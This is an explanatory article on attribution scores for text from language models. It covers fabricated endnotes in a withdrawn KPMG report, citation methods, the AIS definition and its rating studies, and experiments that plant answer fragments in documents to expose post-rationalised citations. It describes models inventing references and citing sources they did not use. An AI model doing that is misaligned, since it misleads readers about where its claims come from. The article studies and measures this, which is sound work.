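# Evidence attribution and attribution scores for text produced by generative models

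## Generated claims, citations and the question of support

Evidence attribution is the practice of linking the statements in a machine-written text to sources that a reader can consult. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly producing a likely continuation of the text. It can produce citations the same way, so a cited source may not support the statement it accompanies. An attribution score measures how many of a text's claims, or individual checkable statements, a reader could confirm from the sources given for them. Researchers use these scores to compare systems, and developers use them to filter and correct answers and to train models.

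"Attribution" can also mean tracing a model's output to its training data or working out who wrote an anonymous text, but neither meaning applies here.

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after several of the organisations in it objected to what KPMG had written about them (Constantin 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). GPTZero reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the 45 endnotes to the report's case studies pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 gave a real source an altered title or invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software for checking references, so it has an interest in the finding, but the Financial Times confirmed several of the errors.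 GPTZero inferred from the consistency of the errors that a language model had produced them.

For the 33 endnotes that GPTZero could match to a source, it also rated whether the source supported the case study. It found that 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not. These ratings had little relation to the accuracy of the bibliographic details, so accurate details are weak evidence of support. Six of the 16 endnotes with the worst errors in title, author or date still led to a source that supported the text, while only one of the five accurate endnotes led to a source that fully supported it. Another of the five cites a real magazine article about UBS and a Microsoft AI platform for KPMG's claim that the bank runs AI agents across investment advice, risk management and compliance. The article does not describe this, and UBS called the claims "factually incorrect", according to International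 Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*.

### Where the citations come from

A language model working from memory has no record of where it learned a fact, and when it lacks a fact it often writes a plausible substitute. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this guessing to training and standard tests that reward a lucky guess over an admission of uncertainty. A model can guess the author, title and year of a reference in the same way.

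In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds documents relevant to the question, and the model receives them with the question and an instruction to base its answer on them. This gives the model sources to cite, but Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that it does not by itself produce citations. A developer still has to add a mechanism that ties parts of the answer to particular documents.

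Deep research agents search and read over many steps, then write a long report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe how three leading open-source systems divide the work. A searcher condenses the pages that the search engine returns, a researcher turns the condensed material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The agent that writes the final version of a sentence often works from notes on summaries, and the sentence can depart from its source or lose its citation at each handover. Hirsch and colleagues checked sentences from each agent against the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's system, AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from a single document lacked necessary context. When the searcher summarised all the documents from a query together, 62% of its sentences had content with no basis in the input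 or a missing or incomplete citation, as did 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes.

Methods also differ in when they add citations. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes between citing while writing, citing afterwards, and choosing the evidence first.

Citing while writing takes little compute because the model needs only one pass. For an early benchmark, described in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a question, five numbered 100-word passages, two worked examples and an instruction to cite. The model wrote its answer with passage numbers in brackets after each statement.

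To test citing afterwards, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached to each statement the best match from 100 retrieved passages. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers were nearly as accurate as those written with citations, containing 38.3% of the expected short answers compared with 40.4%. But a statement written from memory can be true without any passage in the collection fully supporting it, and the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT cited while writing.

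Later results look better for citing after writing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of each kind, nearly all on the same small model. On Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the most elaborate method for citing afterwards recovered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cites while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was more precise but recovered only 27% of the reference citations, against 74% for citing afterwards. The conflict with the 2023 result is probably smaller than it looks, because the newer method retrieves evidence and verifies each citation before keeping it, whereas the old one just took the nearest match. Saxena and colleagues also found that retrieval mattered more than timing.

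In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model select evidence before it writes. The model copies out relevant passages, and the software drops any that it cannot find word for word in the documents. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each planned sentence. It writes each sentence from its group and the sentences already written, and the group serves as the citation. In question answering, this method cut the cited text from about 2,150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence to 65 and raised an automatic score for support from 49.8 to 78.7. In summaries of several documents, the same score fell from 88.7 to 79.5, so a sentence can lack support even when its evidence is selected in advance. People checking the output needed less than half the effort. The method requires several calls to the model, compared with one for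 citing while writing.

### How a citation can fail

Suppose a model writes, "Lindmere council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021, and noise complaints fell by a third." The town and the sources in these six examples of failure are fictional.

- The source does not exist. The citation names an article in the *Journal of Municipal Acoustics*, and there is no such journal.
- The reader cannot open the source. The link once led to the council's minutes, but the council has since rebuilt its website and the page is gone.
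- The source is off topic. The link opens the Lindmere bus timetable.
- The source is on topic but silent on the claim. It is a council page on how to report a noisy neighbour, with nothing about leaf blowers or the number of complaints.
- The source supports only part of the claim. A newspaper article reports the 2021 ban and gives no figures for complaints.
- The source contradicts the claim. The council's annual report records that councillors voted the ban down.

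Real cases are often harder to classify. One KPMG endnote leads to a Microsoft page about the telecoms company KPN that mentions "agents", but GPTZero found that these agents are human. Another, for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway, best matches a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A third seems to come two paragraphs too late, which would make it misplaced rather than bad.

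When a link leads to an error page, the reader cannot tell whether the address was invented or the page has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two. It classes a failing address as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it does not. Across ten systems, most of them now superseded, 5 to 18% of the addresses failed and 3 to 13% were classed as hallucinated. The archive has gaps, so some of the "hallucinated" pages may once have existed.

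The right fix for a failing link depends on whether the link is stale. Four of OpenAI's models produced no stale links, since none of their failing addresses had an archived copy. This suggests that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. About 65% of the failing links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, and a fresher search index would help with those.

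Checking that a link works doesn't show whether the page supports the claim, and many cited pages don't. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers 761,495 citation pairs from models with web search. In 30.6% of them, the citation was unfaithful to the source, and most of these failures were complete rather than partial.

### Four steps from a text to a score

Any attribution score, whether people or software produce it, requires splitting the text into claims, finding the cited source, judging whether the source supports each claim, and combining the judgements.

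Evaluators must choose how to split a text into claims. Gao and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim, except where the answer was a list. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test for deep research agents, uses a language model to extract separate statements with their web addresses and merge duplicates that cite the same page. If the leaf-blower sentence cites only the newspaper article, it fails when treated as one claim, but splitting it in two gives one success and one failure.

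A scorer can easily find the source when the system drew on a fixed collection of passages. On the open web, it has to download the page, and some sites block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues tested links from three newer models, between 6.6% and 17% of the links, depending on the model, were blocked, mostly by academic publishers. Nearly all of those pages opened in an ordinary browser, so counting them as failures would unfairly lower a model's score for citing journals.

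The judgement compares the claim with the text of the source. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a framework for auditing AI search tools, records the results in a grid with a row for each statement, a column for each source and a tick wherever the source supports the statement. Such a grid has trouble with claims that need two sources. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, but neither is enough without the other. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement before judging it, so their method would accept the pair, while *DeepResearch Bench* judges each page separately and could reject both. Its judge also has only two verdicts, "support" and "not support", so the noisy-neighbour page and the report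 of the failed vote would receive the same verdict.

The judgements are usually averaged. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims.

### Entailment, gold labels and agreement

Most automatic judges rely on entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. "The council banned petrol leaf blowers in March 2021" entails "The council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021", but the second does not entail the first because it doesn't give the month. Entailment does not depend on whether the council actually banned them.

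A verifier is any automatic system that makes this judgement for a claim and its source. Researchers evaluate a verifier by comparing its judgements with gold labels, which are human judgements of the same claims, used as the standard. The counts below, for 100 claims, are invented.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the claim supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
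| People judge the claim unsupported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. (Some papers call it recall, which is easy to confuse with citation recall.) Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Although this verifier accepts 40% of the unsupported claims, it would correctly report that 80% of all the claims are supported, because its eight wrong rejections cancel its eight wrong acceptances.

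A verifier and people agree on 84 claims out of 100, but a verifier that accepts everything would agree with people on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieve. If the first verifier had picked its 80 accepted claims at random, it would have agreed with people 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 for joint acceptances plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint rejections). Its kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is what the verifier that accepts everything would score.

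Raw agreement and kappa can rank judges differently. The automatic judge behind the AI-Q error rates matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for it, higher than in the table despite the lower raw agreement. The raters in that test chose from six labels, and the reported figures imply that they would have agreed by chance only about 37% of the time. Two people labelling the same sentences independently reached a kappa of 0.71.

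## What it means for a sentence to be attributable to a source

People who supply gold labels need a shared definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) provides a widely used one, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Its central test is whether the sentence is accurate when preceded by "According to this source". The test does not assess whether the source itself is right.

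The test can be applied directly to "Lindmere council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021", but it can't be applied to "They banned them that year" until someone has established who banned what, and when. Chatbots often write sentences like the second one, and much of the formal definition exists to deal with them.

### The four conditions

A sentence *s* in a context *c* is AIS if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

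1. Along with the sentence, the system provides *P*, a set of parts of some corpus *K*.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. The sentence's explicature, written *E(c, s)*, is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*".

The corpus can be Wikipedia, a set of web pages or a database of facts, and its parts can be single paragraphs or sentences. The context consists of the sentences before *s* and the time *t* at which someone interprets *s*.

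The linguistic term "explicature" here means a paraphrase that a reader can understand without the preceding sentences, and that is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original read in context. A sentence can have many such paraphrases, but Rashkin and colleagues treat them as one because they all mean the same thing. If the sentence's meaning is unclear, it has no explicature, and *E(c, s)* is NULL. A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time.

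Rashkin and colleagues discuss a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks what Harrison's first solo album was, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". Suppose the system cites a Wikipedia paragraph for this second answer. The paragraph gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001, describes his career with the Beatles, and names "Wonderwall Music", from November 1968, as "his debut solo album".

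The system identifies a source, as required, by citing the paragraph. The same answer without a citation would not meet the requirement, no matter how well known Harrison's birthday is.

The answer is also interpretable, because the earlier turns make clear who "he" is and which moment the user means. "It was 25" would not be interpretable, since "it" is an odd way to refer to a person and 25 could then be a number of anything. Neither would "The band was The Beatles", because nobody has mentioned a band.

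The explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", is a standalone proposition. The shorter "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not standalone, because it doesn't specify when he was 25. The fragment "25 years old" has the same explicature as the full answer, so even a fragment can be AIS.

The "according to" test remains. The paragraph doesn't give Harrison's age in 1968, so the reader has to work out that February 1943 to November 1968 is 25 years and some months. Rashkin and colleagues allow this kind of reasoning over the cited parts, including arithmetic, so the answer passes.

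Questions and commands cannot be AIS. If the system adds, "Have you heard that album?", the explicature is clear, but a question is not a standalone proposition. The definition therefore misses claims that questions presuppose. For example, "Why did complaints fall after Lindmere's ban?" presupposes that complaints fell. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that evaluators might rate such presuppositions, but they leave this to later work.

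### Why the time of reading matters

"George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, because its meaning is clear once the reader knows the date. Rashkin and colleagues set the time for their example at noon on 21 December 2021. Harrison had then been dead for 20 years, so the Wikipedia paragraph supports the sentence. On the same day in 2010 he had been dead for nine years, and the same paragraph would have contradicted it. A definition that compared only the words of the two texts would give the same result in both years.

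Claims in the present tense are the most likely to be wrongly attributed to an outdated source. Suppose a chatbot writes in 2026 that Ada Pell leads Lindmere council and cites a 2019 newspaper article in which she has that job. The citation fails because the article only supports a claim about 2019. A rater who doesn't check the article's date will probably accept the citation.

Rashkin and colleagues include only the time as context. They accept that a sentence's meaning can also depend on where the reader is or what the reader told the chatbot last week, but they deliberately model two strangers who communicate only by text. They expect that richer settings will need a richer notion of context.

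### How much a reader may infer

In the Harrison example, the reader must do arithmetic and also take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues point out that the second step draws on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums. Few people would object to a reader using such knowledge.

Another of their examples is harder. A source gives the running times of the theatrical editions of three films: 178 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a fan would fill in two missing details without noticing: the source doesn't state that these three films make up the trilogy, and the claim doesn't specify the theatrical editions.

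The definition allows inference without limiting it, but raters are instructed to accept an output only if all of it follows directly from the source. Two example table captions in the instructions illustrate this rule. One table lists the population of Gjilan, a town in Kosovo, by ethnic group. A caption stating that Albanians are the largest group passes, since the reader only has to compare numbers. The other table has figures for a candidate in Costa Rica's 1825 election, broken down by place. A caption that calls these figures "seats" fails because nothing in the table identifies what they count, even though someone who knew the history might guess correctly.

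Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, argue that this boundary is too vague to produce consistent labels. In their example, a newspaper article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and later collected his sixth. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket, so they will find the claim fully supported. Other readers will not see how a source about jackets supports a claim about a tournament.

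Ding and colleagues add a category for such cases, "Out-Dependent". The document supports a sentence that follows from it alone. A sentence is Out-Dependent if it follows from the document and outside knowledge (not counting knowledge of the language) together but not from the document alone, and the annotator has to cite a web page that supplies the missing knowledge. By this standard, Harrison's age is supported, while the length of the trilogy is Out-Dependent.

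Two graduate students applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by a range of models. About 74% of the sentences followed from the document (61% were close paraphrases and 13% took some inference), 9% were Out-Dependent, and about 15% were unfaithful. An evaluator who let raters use what they know could therefore count the Out-Dependent sentences as supported and report 83% support, while a strict evaluator would report 74%. The choice matters even more for some models, such as GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest. In its summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, but 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

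The new category makes the problem visible, which seems to me better than hiding it in a vote, but it doesn't remove it.

 Someone still has to decide what counts as knowledge of the language. That George is usually a man's name could fall on either side.

Partial names can also make attribution hard to judge. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' test items, the system answers that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002. The cited passage contains the same fact, but the sentence about the fund calls him only "mayer", and his full name appears just afterwards, in a mention of "john mayer items". The annotators accepted the answer, but two of the paper's authors, rating it as experts, did not, apparently because the difference in names leaves some doubt that the passage is about the same person. In a similar item about an award to Ann Veneman, the source uses only "she" and "veneman",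 and three of the five annotators rejected the answer. Annotators may have accepted the Mayer answer because the passage includes his full name, or because they already knew who he was.

Some sentences can be read in two ways, only one of which the source supports. In one summary from Ding and colleagues' collection, a factory moves out of the Chinese city of Xiamen "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but gives no date for the move, so it supports the sentence only if "in 2007" refers to the protests. Under AIS, a rater who noticed both readings could reject the sentence as unclear, but a rater who noticed only one would go on to check it against the source. Such cases make up under 1% of the collection's sentences.

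### Who the generic hearer is

Ding and colleagues also object to the "generic hearer" in the definition. Real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and a definition based on an average person gives no guidance when annotators disagree, for example about golf.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) had already called the generic hearer a theoretical idealisation in the journal version of their paper. They write that in practice judgements come from a sample of raters, who may differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test. They regard some disagreement as unavoidable, since journalists, researchers and judges also disagree legitimately about what a text supports.

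This is a fair defence of using several raters, but it makes the score depend on who is in the sample. A panel of five golfers and a panel of five non-golfers could reach opposite majorities on the Nicklaus summary while both following the definition. The evaluator also sets the "chosen level of confidence", which adds more freedom. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that AIS does not settle how far a system may move from the wording of its sources, and that its users have to decide this.

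The idea is even harder to apply to technical sources. Under the instructions, raters flag an item, which removes it from their queue, if judging it takes expert knowledge. One example is a table of enzymes and reactions cited in an answer about the Krebs cycle, a process by which cells release energy. A generic hearer couldn't affirm much about that table. Because raters flag such items, the published scores provide little evidence of how well systems cite chemistry.

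### What happened when people applied the test

The raters were nine full-time, paid annotators in Hyderabad, all native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. They trained on pilots of 50 to 100 items and wrote a justification for every rating. The researchers used these justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions.

Five annotators rated each item in two stages. They first saw the output without its source and answered whether all of the information in it was interpretable to them. They saw the source only if they answered yes, and then judged whether it fully supported all of that information. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because an annotator who sees it can unknowingly use it to clarify a vague sentence, and then credit the system with being clear.

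The outputs came from four datasets, with 200 outputs per model. QReCC contains conversations in which a user asks a series of factual questions. Wizard of Wikipedia has looser conversations about a topic, based on sentences from Wikipedia. CNN/DM contains news articles with summaries, and ToTTo contains tables with one-sentence descriptions. The models were small and are now long out of date, but the main purpose was to test the rating procedure.

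In the table, each AIS score is the percentage of interpretable outputs that a majority of annotators judged fully supported. Like Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, but it can be used with more than two raters.

| Dataset | AIS scores of the models | AIS score of the human-written references | Alpha among annotators | Alpha against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
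| QReCC | 21.8–87.9 | 87.8 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.8–92.4 | 15.6 | 0.79 | not measured |
| CNN/DM | 87.2–99.4 | 54.1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ToTTo | 85.1–88.6 | 91.0 | 0.74 | not measured |

The scores differed between systems as they should if they measure support. On QReCC, models that answered without the source document scored 25.2 and 21.8, far below models that received it. On CNN/DM, a system that summarizes by copying whole sentences scored 99.4 (all but one of its 180 interpretable summaries passed), while a system that writes its own sentences scored 87.2.

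An AIS score can mislead when it is reported without the interpretability score. On QReCC, one small model that had not been trained for the task had an AIS score of 82.6, close to the best. But only 43% of its answers were interpretable, so just over a third of all its answers passed both stages. After the same model was trained on the task, 99% of its answers were interpretable and about 87% passed both stages.

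The experts were two of the paper's authors, who rated 50 items from each of two datasets and discussed their verdicts until they agreed. They were stricter than the annotators, mostly on vague items such as the one about Mayer. The experts weren't necessarily right. If the standard is a generic hearer, the nine annotators, who had no linguistic training, may be closer to it than two researchers who helped write the definition.

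The disagreement was worse at the first stage, which asked whether summaries were interpretable. Alpha between annotators and experts was −0.04, no better than chance. The annotators accepted a summary that began "university lecturer dr alex russell shares his expert advice", and the experts did not, presumably because it never makes clear what the advice is about. So the annotators rated the support for some summaries that the experts would have rejected.

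### Why one unsupported detail fails the whole output

The instructions include an answer stating that the New York subway opened "in late 1904". The source gives only the year, so the answer fails. Another answer names six basketball players and says each has won the All-Star Game's most valuable player award four times. According to the source, two of them have won it four times and the other four have won it three times, so that answer also fails and gets the same mark as one with no support.

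The strict rule seems harsh on the subway answer, and it penalizes long outputs in general, since every extra sentence is another chance to fail. Rashkin and colleagues concede that some uses call for finer measures. They defend the rule partly because yes-or-no questions are simpler for annotators, and partly because a text can mislead even if each of its sentences has support. For example, reordering sentences can make a pronoun refer to the wrong person or make events seem to happen in the wrong order. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators judge each summary as a whole.

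Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from texts that mislead by reordering true events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and then she goes out with John. If a retelling puts her going out with John first, that seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy even though every event is real. To produce these texts, they had a language model split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them as a smooth story in the new order.

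They then measured how often a checker gives the accurate summary a higher score than the reordered one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which breaks a text into small facts and checks each one separately, scored 50.45 using GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.23 when it read the whole summary at once. A better model might well improve the second score but would do little for the first, because a method that checks facts one at a time doesn't check their order.

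The AIS definition itself applies to single sentences, and it is unclear whether the story about Amy would fail it. If "she went out with John" means, in context, that she did so before the violence, the explicature includes the false order and the sentence fails, but if the order is only suggested, the sentence passes. Raters don't have to decide between these readings when they rate the whole summary.

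*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) instead extends AIS to smaller units, from sentences to clauses. A sentence stating that Obama was both US president and a father of two in 2010 is one standalone proposition, but it can be divided into a claim about the presidency and a claim about the children. A source can then support one claim but not the other, as with the two halves of the leaf-blower sentence. However, checking clauses separately can miss the links between them, as happens with the reordered stories.

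The choice of rating design may not matter much for comparing systems. In the journal version, Rashkin and colleagues had new, untrained annotators rate 200 summaries under the original design and three variants: one without the question about interpretability, one with a five-point scale, and one with a separate rating for each sentence. Rating by sentence took an average of 258 seconds per summary, compared with 204 for the original. All four designs ranked the models in the same order, and none matched the experts significantly better than the others. But experts had rated only 50 summaries, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

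People may not follow the strict rule even when they are told to. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries in which each summary has a single human verdict. They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then combined the scores for each summary by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum reproduces the strict rule, so a summary with one unsupported sentence in three scores 0, while the mean gives it 0.67. The human verdicts correlated better with the mean for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

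Model errors could produce this pattern, since a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to hold. They also looked at summaries that people had accepted even though all five models flagged the same sentence. Of the 78 such sentences they reviewed, 61 were real errors. The AIS annotators had more training than most and were explicitly told to check all of the information, so they may be less likely to overlook such errors. But people are most likely to miss a single small error in a long summary, and alpha among the AIS annotators was lowest on summaries.

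### Why human-written references scored so low

These datasets include human-written reference texts that models learn to imitate. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 15.6% of the references were attributable to identified sources (AIS), a lower share than for any of the models' outputs. In CNN/DM, 54.1% of the references were.

The people who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations were supposed to be engaging as well as informative, and could use the Wikipedia material as they saw fit. When one speaker mentions growing up in Kentucky, the other replies, "my parents are from kentucky!", and adds that they have visited a few times. The reply works well as conversation, but its source is a sentence about where Kentucky is, and no encyclopedia could support these claims about the speaker's personal life.

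The CNN/DM references are the bullet-point highlights that journalists wrote for their articles. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that some highlights draw on a headline or picture that the dataset leaves out, or on what regular readers already know. One article reports that the football club Blackpool wants to sign the defender Thomas Piermayr. The highlights add that Blackpool are bottom of the Championship, which the article doesn't mention but regular readers of the sports pages would know.

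In both cases, the unsupported details may have come from the writers' own knowledge. But a model trained on these references can't tell a journalist's background knowledge from an invention, and it learns that adding unsupported details is part of the task. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a standard model trained on the references scored 39.8, while a version with extra controls to keep it close to the source scored 92.4.

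## Support, truth and actual use of the source

A claim can pass the "according to this source" test and still be false if the source is wrong. It can also pass if the model wrote it from memory without using the source. Support, truth and reliance on the source are separate properties, and the table gives an example of each of the eight combinations. The Berlin examples follow *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). The iPhone example comes from an experiment in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), in which the researchers put a false date into the source.

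| Claim | Cited source | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Did the model rely on the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | A page with that fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | The same page, but the model answered from memory and then found it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | A page that only mentions that Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes | Yes |
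| Berlin is the capital of Germany | A page about Berlin's nightlife | No | Yes | No |
| The first iPhone came out in 1967 | An article altered to give that date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human body cells have 48 chromosomes | A 1950 textbook, but the model answered from memory and then found it | Yes | No | No |
| Noise complaints in Lindmere fell by 30% | A report of a 3% fall, which the model misread | No | No | Yes |
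| Lindmere banned petrol cars in 2021 | The Lindmere bus timetable | No | No | No |

### Why a supported claim can be false

Until 1956, biologists believed that human body cells have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. A claim of 48 that cites a 1950 textbook containing that exact number has full support. Unlike the statement in the 2019 article about Ada Pell, the one in the textbook was meant to hold at any time, so a rater who checks the publication date still has to accept the citation.

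The opposite problem occurs when a model correctly names the capital of Germany but cites a page about nightlife. Buchmann and Gurevych define citation failure as a helpful answer that lacks complete evidence, and response failure as a flawed answer for which no complete evidence exists. The nightlife case is a citation failure, so a better citation fixes it, whereas a response failure needs a different answer. The chromosome claim fits neither category because the answer is wrong but the citation is complete.

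AIS leaves source quality to a separate measure, which makes support easier to rate. A rater can tell whether the textbook gives the number 48 by reading it, but needs to know some biology to tell whether 48 is right. Separate scores also help a developer locate faults. False claims with full support suggest a problem in the document collection, while claims that lack support suggest one in the model or its citation method.

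But measuring source quality would fill only part of the gap. Suppose five equally careful surveys have looked at noise in Lindmere since the ban, and only one found a fall in complaints. A chatbot that cites this survey for the claim that complaints fell would get full marks for both attribution and source quality. Similarly, if a newspaper reports that the council passed the ban and the annual report records that councillors voted it down, the chatbot can cite a source for either version. Citation recall and citation precision don't detect this selection, because both depend only on the sources the answer cites. An evaluator would have to compare the claim with the documents the chatbot left out.

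A model's choice of source can also depend on how the source's authorship is labelled. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) gave three models documents to answer from, with no author labels, true labels ("human" or "language model") or swapped labels. Swapping labels leaves the text unchanged, so any effect must come from the label. Adding labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3 to 18%. According to the 2024 preprint, all three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4) favoured documents with a human label. Earlier research had suggested that models prefer machine-written text, but that research concerned the writing itself, and a label can evidently have the opposite effect. Although these models are now old, the result still matters for scoring, because a model could pass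 over a better document because of its label without lowering its score, provided the document it cites supports the claim.

### When a citation reflects what the model used

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim.

Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin", citing two documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The citation of document 1 is faithful if the model took the answer from it. If the model already had the answer and then searched for a document that matched it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The citation of document 2 is both post-rationalised and wrong, since the model cited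 it only because it contains the word "Berlin".

A reader sees the same answer and the same citation of document 1 whether or not the model used that document. A verifier that compares the claim with the document can't detect the difference either.

Many papers use "faithful" to mean something other than actual use of the source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), for example, defines the faithfulness of cited claims as the share whose source supports them. A score of 0.58 there means that 58% of the cited claims had support. It does not show where the model got those claims.

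Wallat and colleagues also propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or turn to other evidence. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. Their experiment uses irrelevant documents.

### Planting the answer in another document

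The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model received five passages per question and attached citations to short fragments of its answer, typically about four tokens long. The researchers then added one of these fragments to a different document and ran the model again.

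For instance, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. Wallat and colleagues then appended the actor's name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage.

They counted only the cases in which the original fragment appeared again in the new answer. The last column, calculated from their counts, uses all the cases.

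| Document that received the fragment | Cases | Fragment recurred | Model cited the document for it | Share of recurrences | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but previously uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Already cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The figure measures how often the trap succeeded, and the rate for ordinary citations might be higher or lower. The trap also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Command R+ cites about three documents per fragment on average, and in the *Rocky* example it kept both of its original citations. It may well have taken the answer from document 1 and then added the Nixon passage because the name matched. The Nixon passage doesn't support the claim, so a good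 verifier would reject that citation anyway. A verifier can't catch cases in which the document supports the claim but the model didn't use it, and these remain untested.

The inference may be weaker when the document with the planted fragment is relevant. A passage about Apollo Creed that ends with the words "Carl Weathers" comes close to answering the question, so citing it would be a forgivable mistake. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the trap had worked and gave the model only the altered document. It reproduced the fragment in 14 to 21% of them, compared with at least 30% when it received documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the answer, but the low rate for the original documents shows that the model's wording is unstable. The test also assumes that adding a document doesn't change how the model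 arrives at its answer, which the researchers acknowledge they could not verify without looking inside the model.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with tighter rules in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

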